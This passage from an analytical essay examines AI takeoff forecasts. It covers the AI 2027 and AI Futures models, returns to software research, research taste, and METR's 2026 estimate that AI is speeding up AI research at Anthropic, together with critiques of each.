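The multipliers come from guesses and small surveys. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods. Multiplying guesses for separate sources of speed-up gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. Two survey-based methods gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. The method that gave 26 starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast but have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. From informal polls, they estimated that this shortage would cut the gain to about sevenfold. They then added guesses for the effects of having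 more researchers, raising everyone to the level of the best, and losing diversity. Experiment compute therefore affects takeoff only through the multiplier.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* questions these large speed-ups. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody can speed up limit how fast the whole can go. Kokotajlo and Lifland had addressed this objection in the forecast, arguing that even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI couldn't make it any faster, AI could still more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments, because researchers would need fewer of them. The essay's author conceded in the comments that the argument depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones, but thought the estimates of human-only years might still deserve scrutiny. Lifland told AXRP that these estimates were the method's biggest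 weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

### A return inferred from one gap

The 4 years for the first gap came from imagining what the AI might still lack. If it only needed new training environments, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people would take about 2 years to close the gap. If it needed much more efficient training or a scientific advance, they guessed about 5. They used a closely related guess to work out r:

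1. By the time an AI matches the company's median researcher, researchers will have done about 10 years' worth of work at the 2025 pace.
2. People would then need about 5 more years to build a superhuman AI researcher. This takes the total from 10 to 15, or log2(15/10) = 0.58 doublings.
3. The same step makes research about 5 times faster, or 2.3 doublings. This is based on a survey of eight current or former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
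4. So r = 2.3 / 0.58, or about 4.

This calculation uses no measured efficiency rate. The survey informs the numerator, but the denominator depends on two judgements, the 10 years and the 5-year gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the gap an 80 percent interval of 1 to 25 years. With the other numbers unchanged, a gap of 1 year gives an r of 17 and a gap of 25 years gives 1.3. Every value in their interval implies accelerating progress, because r falls below 1 only if the gap exceeds 40 years.

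The 5-year guess also determines the later gaps. A superintelligent AI researcher is two steps further on, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it needs twice as many doublings of total research. That raises the total from 15 years' worth to 15 × 1.5², or about 34, a difference of 19 years. They scaled up this difference to get the 95-year gap.

The published milestones imply a return, r, lower than 4. Between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher, total research grows from 15 to 34 years' worth (1.2 doublings) and the multiplier grows tenfold (3.3 doublings), so r is about 2.8. For the last gap between milestones, r is about 1.6. The AI Futures Project, which replaced both forecasts with a new model in December 2025, gives values of 2.77 and 1.56 and describes r as "crudely estimated".

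The values of r determine how sharply takeoff accelerates. For research speed to double, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but researchers do the work twice as fast:

time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This gives 0.64 for an r of 2.77 and 0.78 for an r of 1.56, or about 0.7 overall. These figures are for doublings of research speed, while Davidson and Houlden count doublings of the number of copies. In their model, with p at 0.3, the number of copies has to double 3.3 times for research speed to double once. With their median r of 1.2, each doubling of research speed takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, so research accelerates much more sharply in the AI 2027 forecast.

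Kokotajlo and Lifland defend a higher r than Davidson's because rates measured at a fixed capability leave out new capabilities. They suggest that an old algorithm might never match some new ones however much compute it had, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his r to allow for new capabilities, but they consider this too little. Their argument is a reasonable one for an r above Davidson's, but not for choosing 4 over 2.

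Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a weaker answer to Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had argued that r is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for experiment compute and data. Erdil and Barnett thought that even if r started above 1, it would fall below 1 after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that these constraints matter but replied that their own estimates of r were higher. They had based those estimates on a guess about how long one step would take, so their reply adds no evidence about how much the constraints reduce r.

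## The AI Futures Model of December 2025 and its revisions

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both AI 2027 forecasts with a single model that covers progress from today's systems to superintelligence. The old timelines forecast had treated labour as the only input to software research. The new model adds experiment compute, which alone delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about a year with Eli Lifland's median settings. Allowing for diminishing returns and expecting less help from early AI systems together add about two more years.

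The path has two main milestones. An *Automated Coder* can replace a company's whole coding staff while using 5 percent of the company's compute. A superhuman AI researcher can also choose experiments as well as the company's best human, so the company no longer needs human researchers. AI 2027 also required a superhuman AI researcher to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

### From coders to software

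A reader who had gone through the model with two of its developers summarised its equations in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The loop has five steps:

1. **Coding labour.** The model splits coding into many tasks. The share that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and people and AI systems divide the work between them. Tasks barely substitute for one another, so the neglected ones hold up the rest. The model then takes roughly the square root of the total, because coders working in parallel get in each other's way. Call the result L.
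2. **Experiment throughput.** Coders need chips to run experiments on, and the chips need coders. With C for experiment compute, throughput is X = [α(C^0.65)^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where α is the weight on compute and ρ is about −0.155.
3. **Research effort.** This is throughput times research taste, X × T.
4. **Software.** Research effort raises S by the usual equation, (1/S) dS/dt = a X T S^(−β). The penalty for parallel work is already in L, so effort needs no exponent λ.
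5. **Effective compute.** S multiplies physical training compute to give E. A higher E lets AI do more coding tasks and improves its taste, which starts the loop again.

The value of ρ in the second step means that labour and compute are slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/1.155, or 0.87. This is between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, 2.58 and about zero. Because the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on throughput, though it can be very high. Suppose α is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1. Multiplying coding labour by a hundred then raises throughput 2.9-fold, multiplying it by ten thousand raises throughput 6.7-fold, and unlimited labour would raise it 88-fold. The developers are very uncertain about the gain from unlimited coding labour, and their own 90 percent interval for it runs from 2 to 201.

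In this model, better algorithms don't increase the effective amount of compute available for experiments. In the same example, ten times as many chips for experiments would double throughput if labour stayed the same.

### Does better software mean more workers?

S multiplies only training compute, but it does raise the number of AI coders that a given amount of runtime compute supports. Once effective compute passes the level at which AI can first do a task, the labour supplied by each unit of runtime compute grows as a power of effective compute:

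labour per unit of runtime compute ∝ (E / E_task)^η

Here E_task is the level at which AI can first do the task. If η is 1, doubling S would double both effective training compute and the number of coders, as in Davidson's model. If η is 0.5, the number of coders would follow the square-root rule for running costs. The AI Futures Model can therefore avoid counting a training gain twice, although a poor choice of η could still lead to double counting.

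The formula is harder to defend when E rises because a company buys more training chips. Better software can make a model of a given ability smaller, but a bigger training run usually produces a larger model, which takes more compute to run. The exponent has to cover both cases, along with any gain in how much useful work a more capable coder does. The equations also have no separate term for techniques such as quantization, which reduce the compute needed to run a model without improving training.

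An error here has a limited effect because later steps in the model dampen changes in coding labour, though not changes in taste. In the example above, doubling the number of coders raises L by about 41 percent and throughput by 19 percent.

### Research taste

Once AI does all the coding, experiments become the bottleneck. The ceiling on experiment throughput then limits how much extra coders can add, while better research taste gets more progress out of each experiment. This is the main reason the AI Futures Project tracks taste instead of converting every improvement into parallel workers, which is what Davidson and Houlden do. In the equations, doubling taste doubles research effort, whatever the supply of chips.

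The model gives a company's median researcher a taste of 1. At Lifland's December settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, meaning that their experiments are 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's. The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or 1.53.

An AI system's position on this scale rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so its taste grows as a power of effective compute. AI systems replace the researchers they outperform, and the company's taste is the average taste of whoever remains. This average therefore rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers.

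A superintelligent AI researcher, as AI 2027 defines it, is three times as far above the median as the best human. At 9.3 standard deviations above the median, its taste would be 3.7³, or about 51, times the median researcher's. The reader who summarised the model did not know whether this was realistic. One of the developers replied that the model includes limits that slow the growth of taste, and cited a survey with 12 responses. In the survey, a standard deviation near the top of the human range made about as much difference as one lower down. That supports the formula for human researchers, but it is almost no evidence about a system six standard deviations better than the best of them.

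Another commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objected to treating taste as a general ability. On this view, taste is a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments, and it loses value as the field moves into areas where the old rules don't apply. AI systems could get a head start from textbooks and interviews with experts, but would then need a steady supply of new experiments. If that is right, a shortage of experiment compute would slow the growth of taste as well as throughput. The model leaves this out because it assumes taste depends only on effective compute.

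### When taste alone is enough

Suppose AI does all the research, compute is fixed, and further gains in coding no longer matter. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With training compute fixed, E rises in proportion to S, so taste is proportional to S^m and the research equation becomes

(1/S) dS/dt ∝ S^(m−β)

Software growth accelerates if m exceeds β, and the AI Futures Project calls this acceleration a taste-only singularity. The condition is the same as the familiar test of whether r exceeds 1, with r = m/β.

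The formula for successive doublings in the AI 2027 forecast, 2^(1/r − 1), applies here too, with research effort in place of research speed:

time for one doubling of effort ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(β/m − 1)

Lifland's median settings from December give β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, so r is 0.79 and each doubling of effort takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. At the median, taste alone would not sustain an explosion. But the settings are uncertain, and m exceeds β in 38 percent of Lifland's simulations. In 17 percent, progress accelerates at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

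These values look quite different from Davidson and Houlden's. They count a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of copies, each of which multiplies the pace of research by 2^0.3. In Lifland's units, their feedback is therefore 0.6 and their β is 0.5. They expect ideas to get harder to find more quickly than Lifland does, but their feedback is more than twice as strong, partly because it includes the effect of more and faster workers, while m covers only taste.

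*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an earlier note on the same idea, argues that even if taste can't sustain an explosion by itself, its gains add to those from speed, the number of copies and coordination between them, and the total might cross the threshold. The 38 percent is therefore not the chance of acceleration from all sources together.

Growth in compute matters even more. Say AI does all the coding and labour is so plentiful that throughput grows as experiment compute to the power 0.65. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate g_C, steady growth requires

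β g_S = m (g_S + g_C) + 0.65 g_C

With Lifland's median values, g_S is 13 times g_C, so each doubling of compute would eventually bring 13 doublings of software. The ratio is this high because m is so close to β that the feedback cancels most of the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Software would take time to reach that pace and might hit its limits first, but the calculation helps explain why many simulations without a taste-only singularity have a fast takeoff. In the median simulation, superintelligence arrives five years after the Automated Coder.

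In August 2026 Lifland raised his estimates for taste because of an unpublished evaluation by a new organisation, P-Zero Research. Brendan Halstead, who was setting the model's parameters for the first time, also drew on it. Daniel Kokotajlo left his estimates unchanged because he already expected taste to improve faster than either of them did. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results on tasks where the outcome of a research choice can be checked. The table scales the December value of m by each forecaster's settings and keeps β at 0.315 throughout. "Taste slope" is how fast an AI system moves up the scale of standard deviations as effective compute grows.

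| Settings | Taste slope | Best researcher ÷ median | m | Each doubling of effort takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 × the last |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 × |
| Brendan Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 × |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August | 3 | about 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 × |

These aren't the forecasters' own results, since they may also disagree about β. But moderate disagreement about taste is enough to turn a slowdown into an acceleration, and none of the three can cite much published data.

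### Where a measured rate enters

The model takes the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024 as an input. According to the summary in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, this is one of several settings that can make the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence longer than six and a half years.

The rate also constrains β. When research effort and software both grow steadily, step 4 requires β to equal the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of software. For example, Lifland's 2025 notes, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, put software progress at 6.3-fold a year. At that rate, a β of 0.315 is consistent with research effort growing about 1.8-fold a year. If software grew faster on the same effort, ideas must be easier to find and β must be lower.

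Changing only β would be a mistake, because a higher rate of software growth also lowers m. The developers estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly, in calendar time, AI systems have moved through the human range on a variety of measures. If software has grown faster than they thought, so has effective compute, and each doubling of effective compute has produced less improvement.

The next table shows the size of this effect if research effort grew 1.8-fold a year, training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, and Lifland's median values are right when software grows 6.3-fold. The last two columns give the time for each doubling of effort relative to the previous doubling.

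| Software growth per year | β | m left at 0.248 | m recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.53 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 6.3× | 0.32 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10× | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 20× | 0.19 | 0.86 | 1.04 |

If only β changes, Anson Ho's guess of tenfold yearly progress takes the model almost to the threshold, and twentyfold progress takes it well past. If m changes too, neither rate is enough, and software would have to improve about 33-fold a year to reach the threshold. This is because m/β then depends on the software rate only through software's share of the growth in effective compute, which rises slowly, from 55 percent at 6.3-fold yearly progress to 67 percent at 20-fold. A model that measures its feedback in taste is therefore less sensitive to the disputed efficiency rate than one that calculates r by dividing that rate by research input.

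Growth in research effort is no easier to measure, since it includes changes in human taste and depends on assumptions about how labour and compute combine. The AI Futures Project also implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, so in its model a shortage of data never slows research by itself. Lifland thinks modelling data explicitly would lengthen timelines somewhat, at least where AI-generated data can't fully replace human data.

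The same assumption could bias β. Leaving out the fast-growing effort that goes into better data would make β too low, which would make acceleration look too easy, as it would in Epoch AI's estimates of r.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests how much the AI Futures Model's conclusions depend on its complexity and finds them fairly robust to simplification. A higher β and slower automation delay near-complete automation of AI research more than any other setting. How to measure algorithmic progress is one of the two main uncertainties. The simpler model projects that software efficiency will improve by a factor of 1,000 to 100 million by 2035. Over nine years, that is roughly 2- to 8-fold a year, so yearly rates that look fairly close produce an enormous range of software levels.

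### Effective compute as a benchmark score

Until August 2026, the model's website displayed progress as effective compute, which nobody can observe directly. It now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains the change by noting that software efficiency is the saving in training compute at an equal level of capability, so it is undefined until someone chooses a measure of capability.

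The new scale is a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute. Two conditions determine the line. Effective compute in August has to correspond to a score of 161, and its current growth rate has to correspond to 15 points a year. If g_E is the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, then

ECI = 161 + (15 / g_E) × log10(E / E_August)

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software 6.3-fold, g_E is 1.45 and each OOM adds about 10 ECI points. If software grows only threefold, g_E is 1.13 and each OOM adds about 13 points. Both assumptions fit the current score and trend, so the ECI alone isn't enough to determine how fast software is improving.

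One more measurement could separate software progress from growth in physical compute. If a developer trained models of different sizes with the same software, comparing their scores would give the number of points an OOM of training compute is worth. Dividing 15 points a year by that number gives g_E, and subtracting the growth in physical compute leaves software progress. If an OOM is worth 10 points, software supplies 0.85 OOMs a year, or a factor of 7; if it is worth 15, software supplies 0.35, or a factor of 2.2. Ho, Denain and colleagues made this measurement with the Llama models, but the number of points per OOM varied a lot from one generation to the next.

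The straight line also assumes that each OOM adds the same number of points whatever the software, so the scaling lines for different software are parallel by assumption. The forecasters acknowledge that training compute alone is a less and less convincing summary of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are obvious reasons.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 on this scale, five points above the August figure. That gain equals four months of progress at the trend rate, or a threefold increase in effective compute at 10 points per OOM. The score doesn't show how much of the gain came from software and how much from a bigger training run, and one release is weak evidence of a trend.

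### Removing AI's help from the baseline

The second August change corrects an error in how the model used past trends. The developers had used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They simulated how effective compute would have grown if only humans did the research, and matched this to the observed growth in time horizons to find how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon required. They then extrapolated to the time horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need.

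The old calculation assumed that present-day progress was the same as it would have been without AI. In December that was nearly true in the model, since Lifland's median settings implied that AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only 1.1. But the observed trend already includes whatever help AI gives, so matching it to slower, human-only growth makes each doubling of the time horizon appear to require less progress than it does. When the simulation then runs forward with AI's help included, it counts the speed-up twice and reaches the requirement too soon.

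Suppose that without AI, training compute would grow 0.65 OOMs a year and software 0.80, for a total of 1.45. If AI speeds up software growth by a factor of 1.1, the total rises to 1.53, and the old method underestimates the wait for an Automated Coder by about 5 percent, assuming the speed-up stays constant. With a constant speed-up of 2, the total is 2.25 and the old method underestimates the wait by 36 percent. The correction therefore matters much more for the forecasts of November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up research substantially and that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027.

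Other takeoff models face the same problem if they treat a recent rate of efficiency improvement as the pace of human research alone. An estimate from 2024 is fairly safe to use this way, but one from late 2026 may already include a good deal of AI labour. Multiplying that later estimate by a forecast of how much AI speeds up research would count the labour twice.

The August update also reduced the model's dependence on time horizons by adding two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, one based on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up a company's programmers) and the other on revenue. In a simple version with Kokotajlo's median estimates, coding uplift is now 2 and has to reach 20. The amount above 1 doubles every 5 months, so going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, though the forecasters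 note that their existing views may have unconsciously biased their choice of estimates.

These methods change how much effective compute the first milestone needs, but not the equation for software. The April revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had also mostly concerned the milestone. New time-horizon data and lower requirements for an Automated Coder had moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. A shorter forecast from this model therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a higher estimate of software progress.

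### Waiting for the next training run

In the December version, a better algorithm raised effective compute as soon as researchers found it. The August version simulates the leading company's training runs, so new training methods have no effect on the company's AI researchers until it has trained a model with them. Forethought's retraining variant accounts for the same delay by adjusting how fast successive doublings shorten.

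The delay hardly matters at today's pace. If software doubles every eight months and a training run takes three months, the finished model is about 1.3-fold behind the latest software, because it uses the methods available when the run began. If software doubles every month, the same run leaves the model 8-fold behind. With m at 0.248, an 8-fold gap makes the research staff's taste 1.7 times worse than if the company could have applied the new software at once. The faster research goes, the more the delay holds it back, unless the company shortens its runs and accepts less training compute in each.

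The company also has to divide its chips between training and experiments, and the December model used fixed shares. Halstead explained in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* why he hadn't used the optimal split. A company that only wanted the strongest possible model on 31 December would use all its chips for experiments for part of the year, then switch them all to training. No company operates that way, and finding a more realistic optimum means choosing the size and length of each training run as well as the compute for experiments.

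According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, simulating training runs makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. It also lets the forecasters estimate the effect of a government limit on compute for AI development, since such a limit would now slow both the discovery of new methods and their arrival in a working model. Halstead still thinks the model leaves out other sequential steps, so he gives a 25 percent chance that the time from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything will be at least six months, regardless of the simulation's result.

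## METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project's main evidence for bringing its forecasts forward in November 2026 was a capability trend at Anthropic. METR had published the trend five days earlier in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Because the trend tracks capability rather than efficiency, a modeller who wants to use it in a takeoff model has to work out how much of the faster progress came from software, and how much of it AI caused.

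METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

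METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### From 15 points a year to 29

The published evidence is mostly about AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimates the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

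That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. When METR changed its assumptions, including how it estimated the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

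Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks these models also rule out the simpler explanation that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise kept to the old trend. But scores may have both jumped and started rising faster. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replots METR's graph and shows that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A modeller should project only the slope forward, since nobody knows when the next jump will come.

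Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose when it did so. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Even the people who saw this evidence found several plausible interpretations for much of it. A Chinese press account, 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), notes that the public version omits the estimates of algorithmic progress and the key research inputs. Those are the two quantities needed to calculate r for Anthropic.

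### From total progress to software

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. With progress at 1.9 times its old pace, the excess is 0.9, so AI's part is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Lifland and colleagues accordingly use 1.7 as the speed-up due to AI. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 would give 1.8.

The 1.7 applies to all progress, including the part that comes from bigger training runs. If software supplied half of progress before the acceleration and training compute has kept growing at the same rate, software has to supply the whole increase. The formula from the AI 2027 timelines forecast, run backwards, gives its speed:

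1.7 = 0.5 × m + 0.5, and so m = 2.4

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the evidence for this. METR's conclusion supports the second condition.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if software makes overall progress twice as fast, software itself must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The lower figure assumes that software supplied two thirds of earlier progress, and the higher figure assumes half. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 is for overall progress, and they warn that it means much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Their main model simulates effective compute directly, so they can compare it with the 1.7 figure without separating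 out software first.

The table applies the same two steps to the other readings of the index. METR made its 80 percent guess about its main estimate, so the other rows are only illustrations.

| Reading of the index | Total progress | Speed-up due to AI | Software speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternatives | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
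| Slope after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest of METR's alternatives | 2.9 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The conversion enlarges every difference because it divides by software's share of total progress, which is less than one. It also implies very high efficiency rates. In Lifland's 2025 notes, training compute grew 0.65 OOMs a year and software efficiency grew 0.80, or 6.3-fold. Raising the total of 1.45 by a factor of 1.7 gives 2.47 OOMs, and subtracting 0.65 for compute leaves 1.82 for software, or about 65-fold a year. For the speed of software progress from all causes, the factor is 1.9, which gives nearly 130-fold a year. Both rates are above Anson Ho's 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though Ho published it when the acceleration was only a few months old.

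A takeoff model can use the rate from all causes as the current growth rate of S, and the speed-up due to AI to check the model's estimate of how much AI systems contribute. Neither number is a value of r, and Cotra points out that neither will last unless AI's contribution keeps growing.

### How the AI Futures Project used it

In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. When the forecasters used their model to reproduce the rough trend of the *AI 2027* scenario, the speedup didn't reach 1.7-fold until around April 2027. METR's estimate therefore implied that events were about five months ahead of the scenario, after previously lagging behind it.

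Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded the simulations that did not match the 1.7. In the rest, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Requiring simulations to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the date later, because it ruled out many of those with the fastest growth. Among simpler methods, extrapolating research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028. Overall, they forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, with a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, unless companies deliberately slow down.

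The model gave this result such a low probability that filtering on it keeps only the more extreme settings. These are the wrong settings to keep if the true speed-up is 1.3, which is within METR's stated range. Weighting each simulation by how well it fits the whole range would move the answer back towards the August forecast, because the model gave small speed-ups a much higher probability than large ones. The forecasters say that their analysis of why the model went wrong is highly preliminary. According to 新智元, they also acknowledge that a public graph supports the 1.9, while the 80 percent and the 1.7 have much less public support.

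### What the index counts

A capability index has advantages over an efficiency study. It counts the effects of reasoning training, better data and tools whenever they raise a score. It also tracks a leading company's best models, including unreleased ones, so its growth is much closer to a frontier gain than to a fixed-capability rate.

But subtracting growth in training compute leaves every other source of progress in the software term. Some of that progress may come from spending on data, or from longer reasoning that uses more runtime compute.

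The conversion also assumes that each OOM of effective compute adds the same number of points before and after October 2025. Suppose it added 10 points before and 15 after, perhaps because new training methods suit the tasks in the index especially well. The old pace of 15 points a year would then be 1.5 OOMs a year and the new pace of 29 points would be 1.9, so total progress would have sped up only 1.3-fold. With compute growing 0.65 OOMs a year throughout, software progress would have sped up 1.5-fold, compared with 2.6-fold if each OOM had always added 10 points. The Llama models that Ho, Denain and colleagues used to measure the slope differed a lot between generations, so a change of this size is plausible.

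An acceleration in a capability trend also doesn't show that AI caused it. Epoch AI tested several curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of the measures, apparently driven by reasoning models. Human researchers could have produced that change with a new training method and more compute to run it.

### How much credit AI deserves

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown by October 2026. Some of the interviews suggest how AI contributes. One researcher used to need a day or two to code an idea and get the experiment running, and now tries more ideas because AI does this work. Another gives agents ten ideas at once to implement and test.

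It would take a great deal of help to explain the trend, though. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour if compute stays on trend. A software speed-up of 2 to 3 then requires a labour speed-up of 4 to 9, and she raises her guess to about 10 because easy ideas run out. By her rule, the factor of 2.4 above would require a labour speed-up of 5.8 before that adjustment. She notes that her guess is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

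The most detailed criticism so far is Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, which takes back some of the support that Tadepalli had earlier given to METR's findings. The 12-fold figure comes from polls on the messaging service Slack, in which staff answered with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. Tadepalli works through what even a 7-fold speed-up would mean. Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers, or lose 91 percent of its experiment compute, than give up its best models. (The first figure follows if progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, since working 7 times faster is then worth having 49 times as many people.)

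OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their headcount, or 30 percent of their team's compute, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a labour speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10 to 12 percent faster. This is a useful comparison, but the figure is probably too low for this purpose. It measures the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already helping, and it comes from a different company. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher, but not by much.

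Tadepalli's other main objection concerns experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without more help from AI. That is 27 percent of the excess of 0.9, which is more than the 20 percent that METR's guess leaves for all causes other than AI. If AI caused half of the excess instead of 80 percent, it would speed up total progress by a factor of 1.45 instead of 1.7, and software progress by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.4. The total speed of software progress from all causes would stay the same.

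Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, although Tadepalli thinks its internal models were weaker than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If better internal models were now the main source of progress, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, since outsiders can't see how large the gap between the companies' internal models is.

Some evidence from Anthropic, however, suggests that progress is accelerating. In August the company said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in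 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This makes the acceleration harder to dismiss as a quirk of one index, but the figures still come from Anthropic's own data.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) takes METR's study as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on fixed compute. More capable models have added more research labour than he expected. Progress also roughly doubled without a shortage of compute stopping it. He thinks this rules out the strictest views about compute bottlenecks, though a bottleneck could still appear later.

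That last inference depends on his assumption that only labour has grown faster than before. If experiment compute has also grown faster, as Tadepalli expects, the doubling is weak evidence of what extra labour can do alone, because an AI company with a fixed stock of chips could not add experiment compute in the same way.

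## Efficiency gains that grow with scale

Bigger training runs, like extra experiment compute, can make a company's research look more productive than it is, because some algorithms beat their predecessors by a wider margin as compute increases. If a company adopts such an algorithm and trains larger models with it every year, measurements against the old algorithm will show steady software progress even if the company's researchers have discovered nothing new.

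In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of the measured progress in language models came about this way. They started from the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 and tried to reproduce it from individual inventions.

### Two changes that matter more at scale

They first ran ablations, replacing parts of a small modern transformer with older versions and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from the post-2017 improvements they tested gives a factor of 3.5, but all of them together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3.

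They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. By contrast, the post-2017 improvements hardly changed the slope of the transformer's scaling line.

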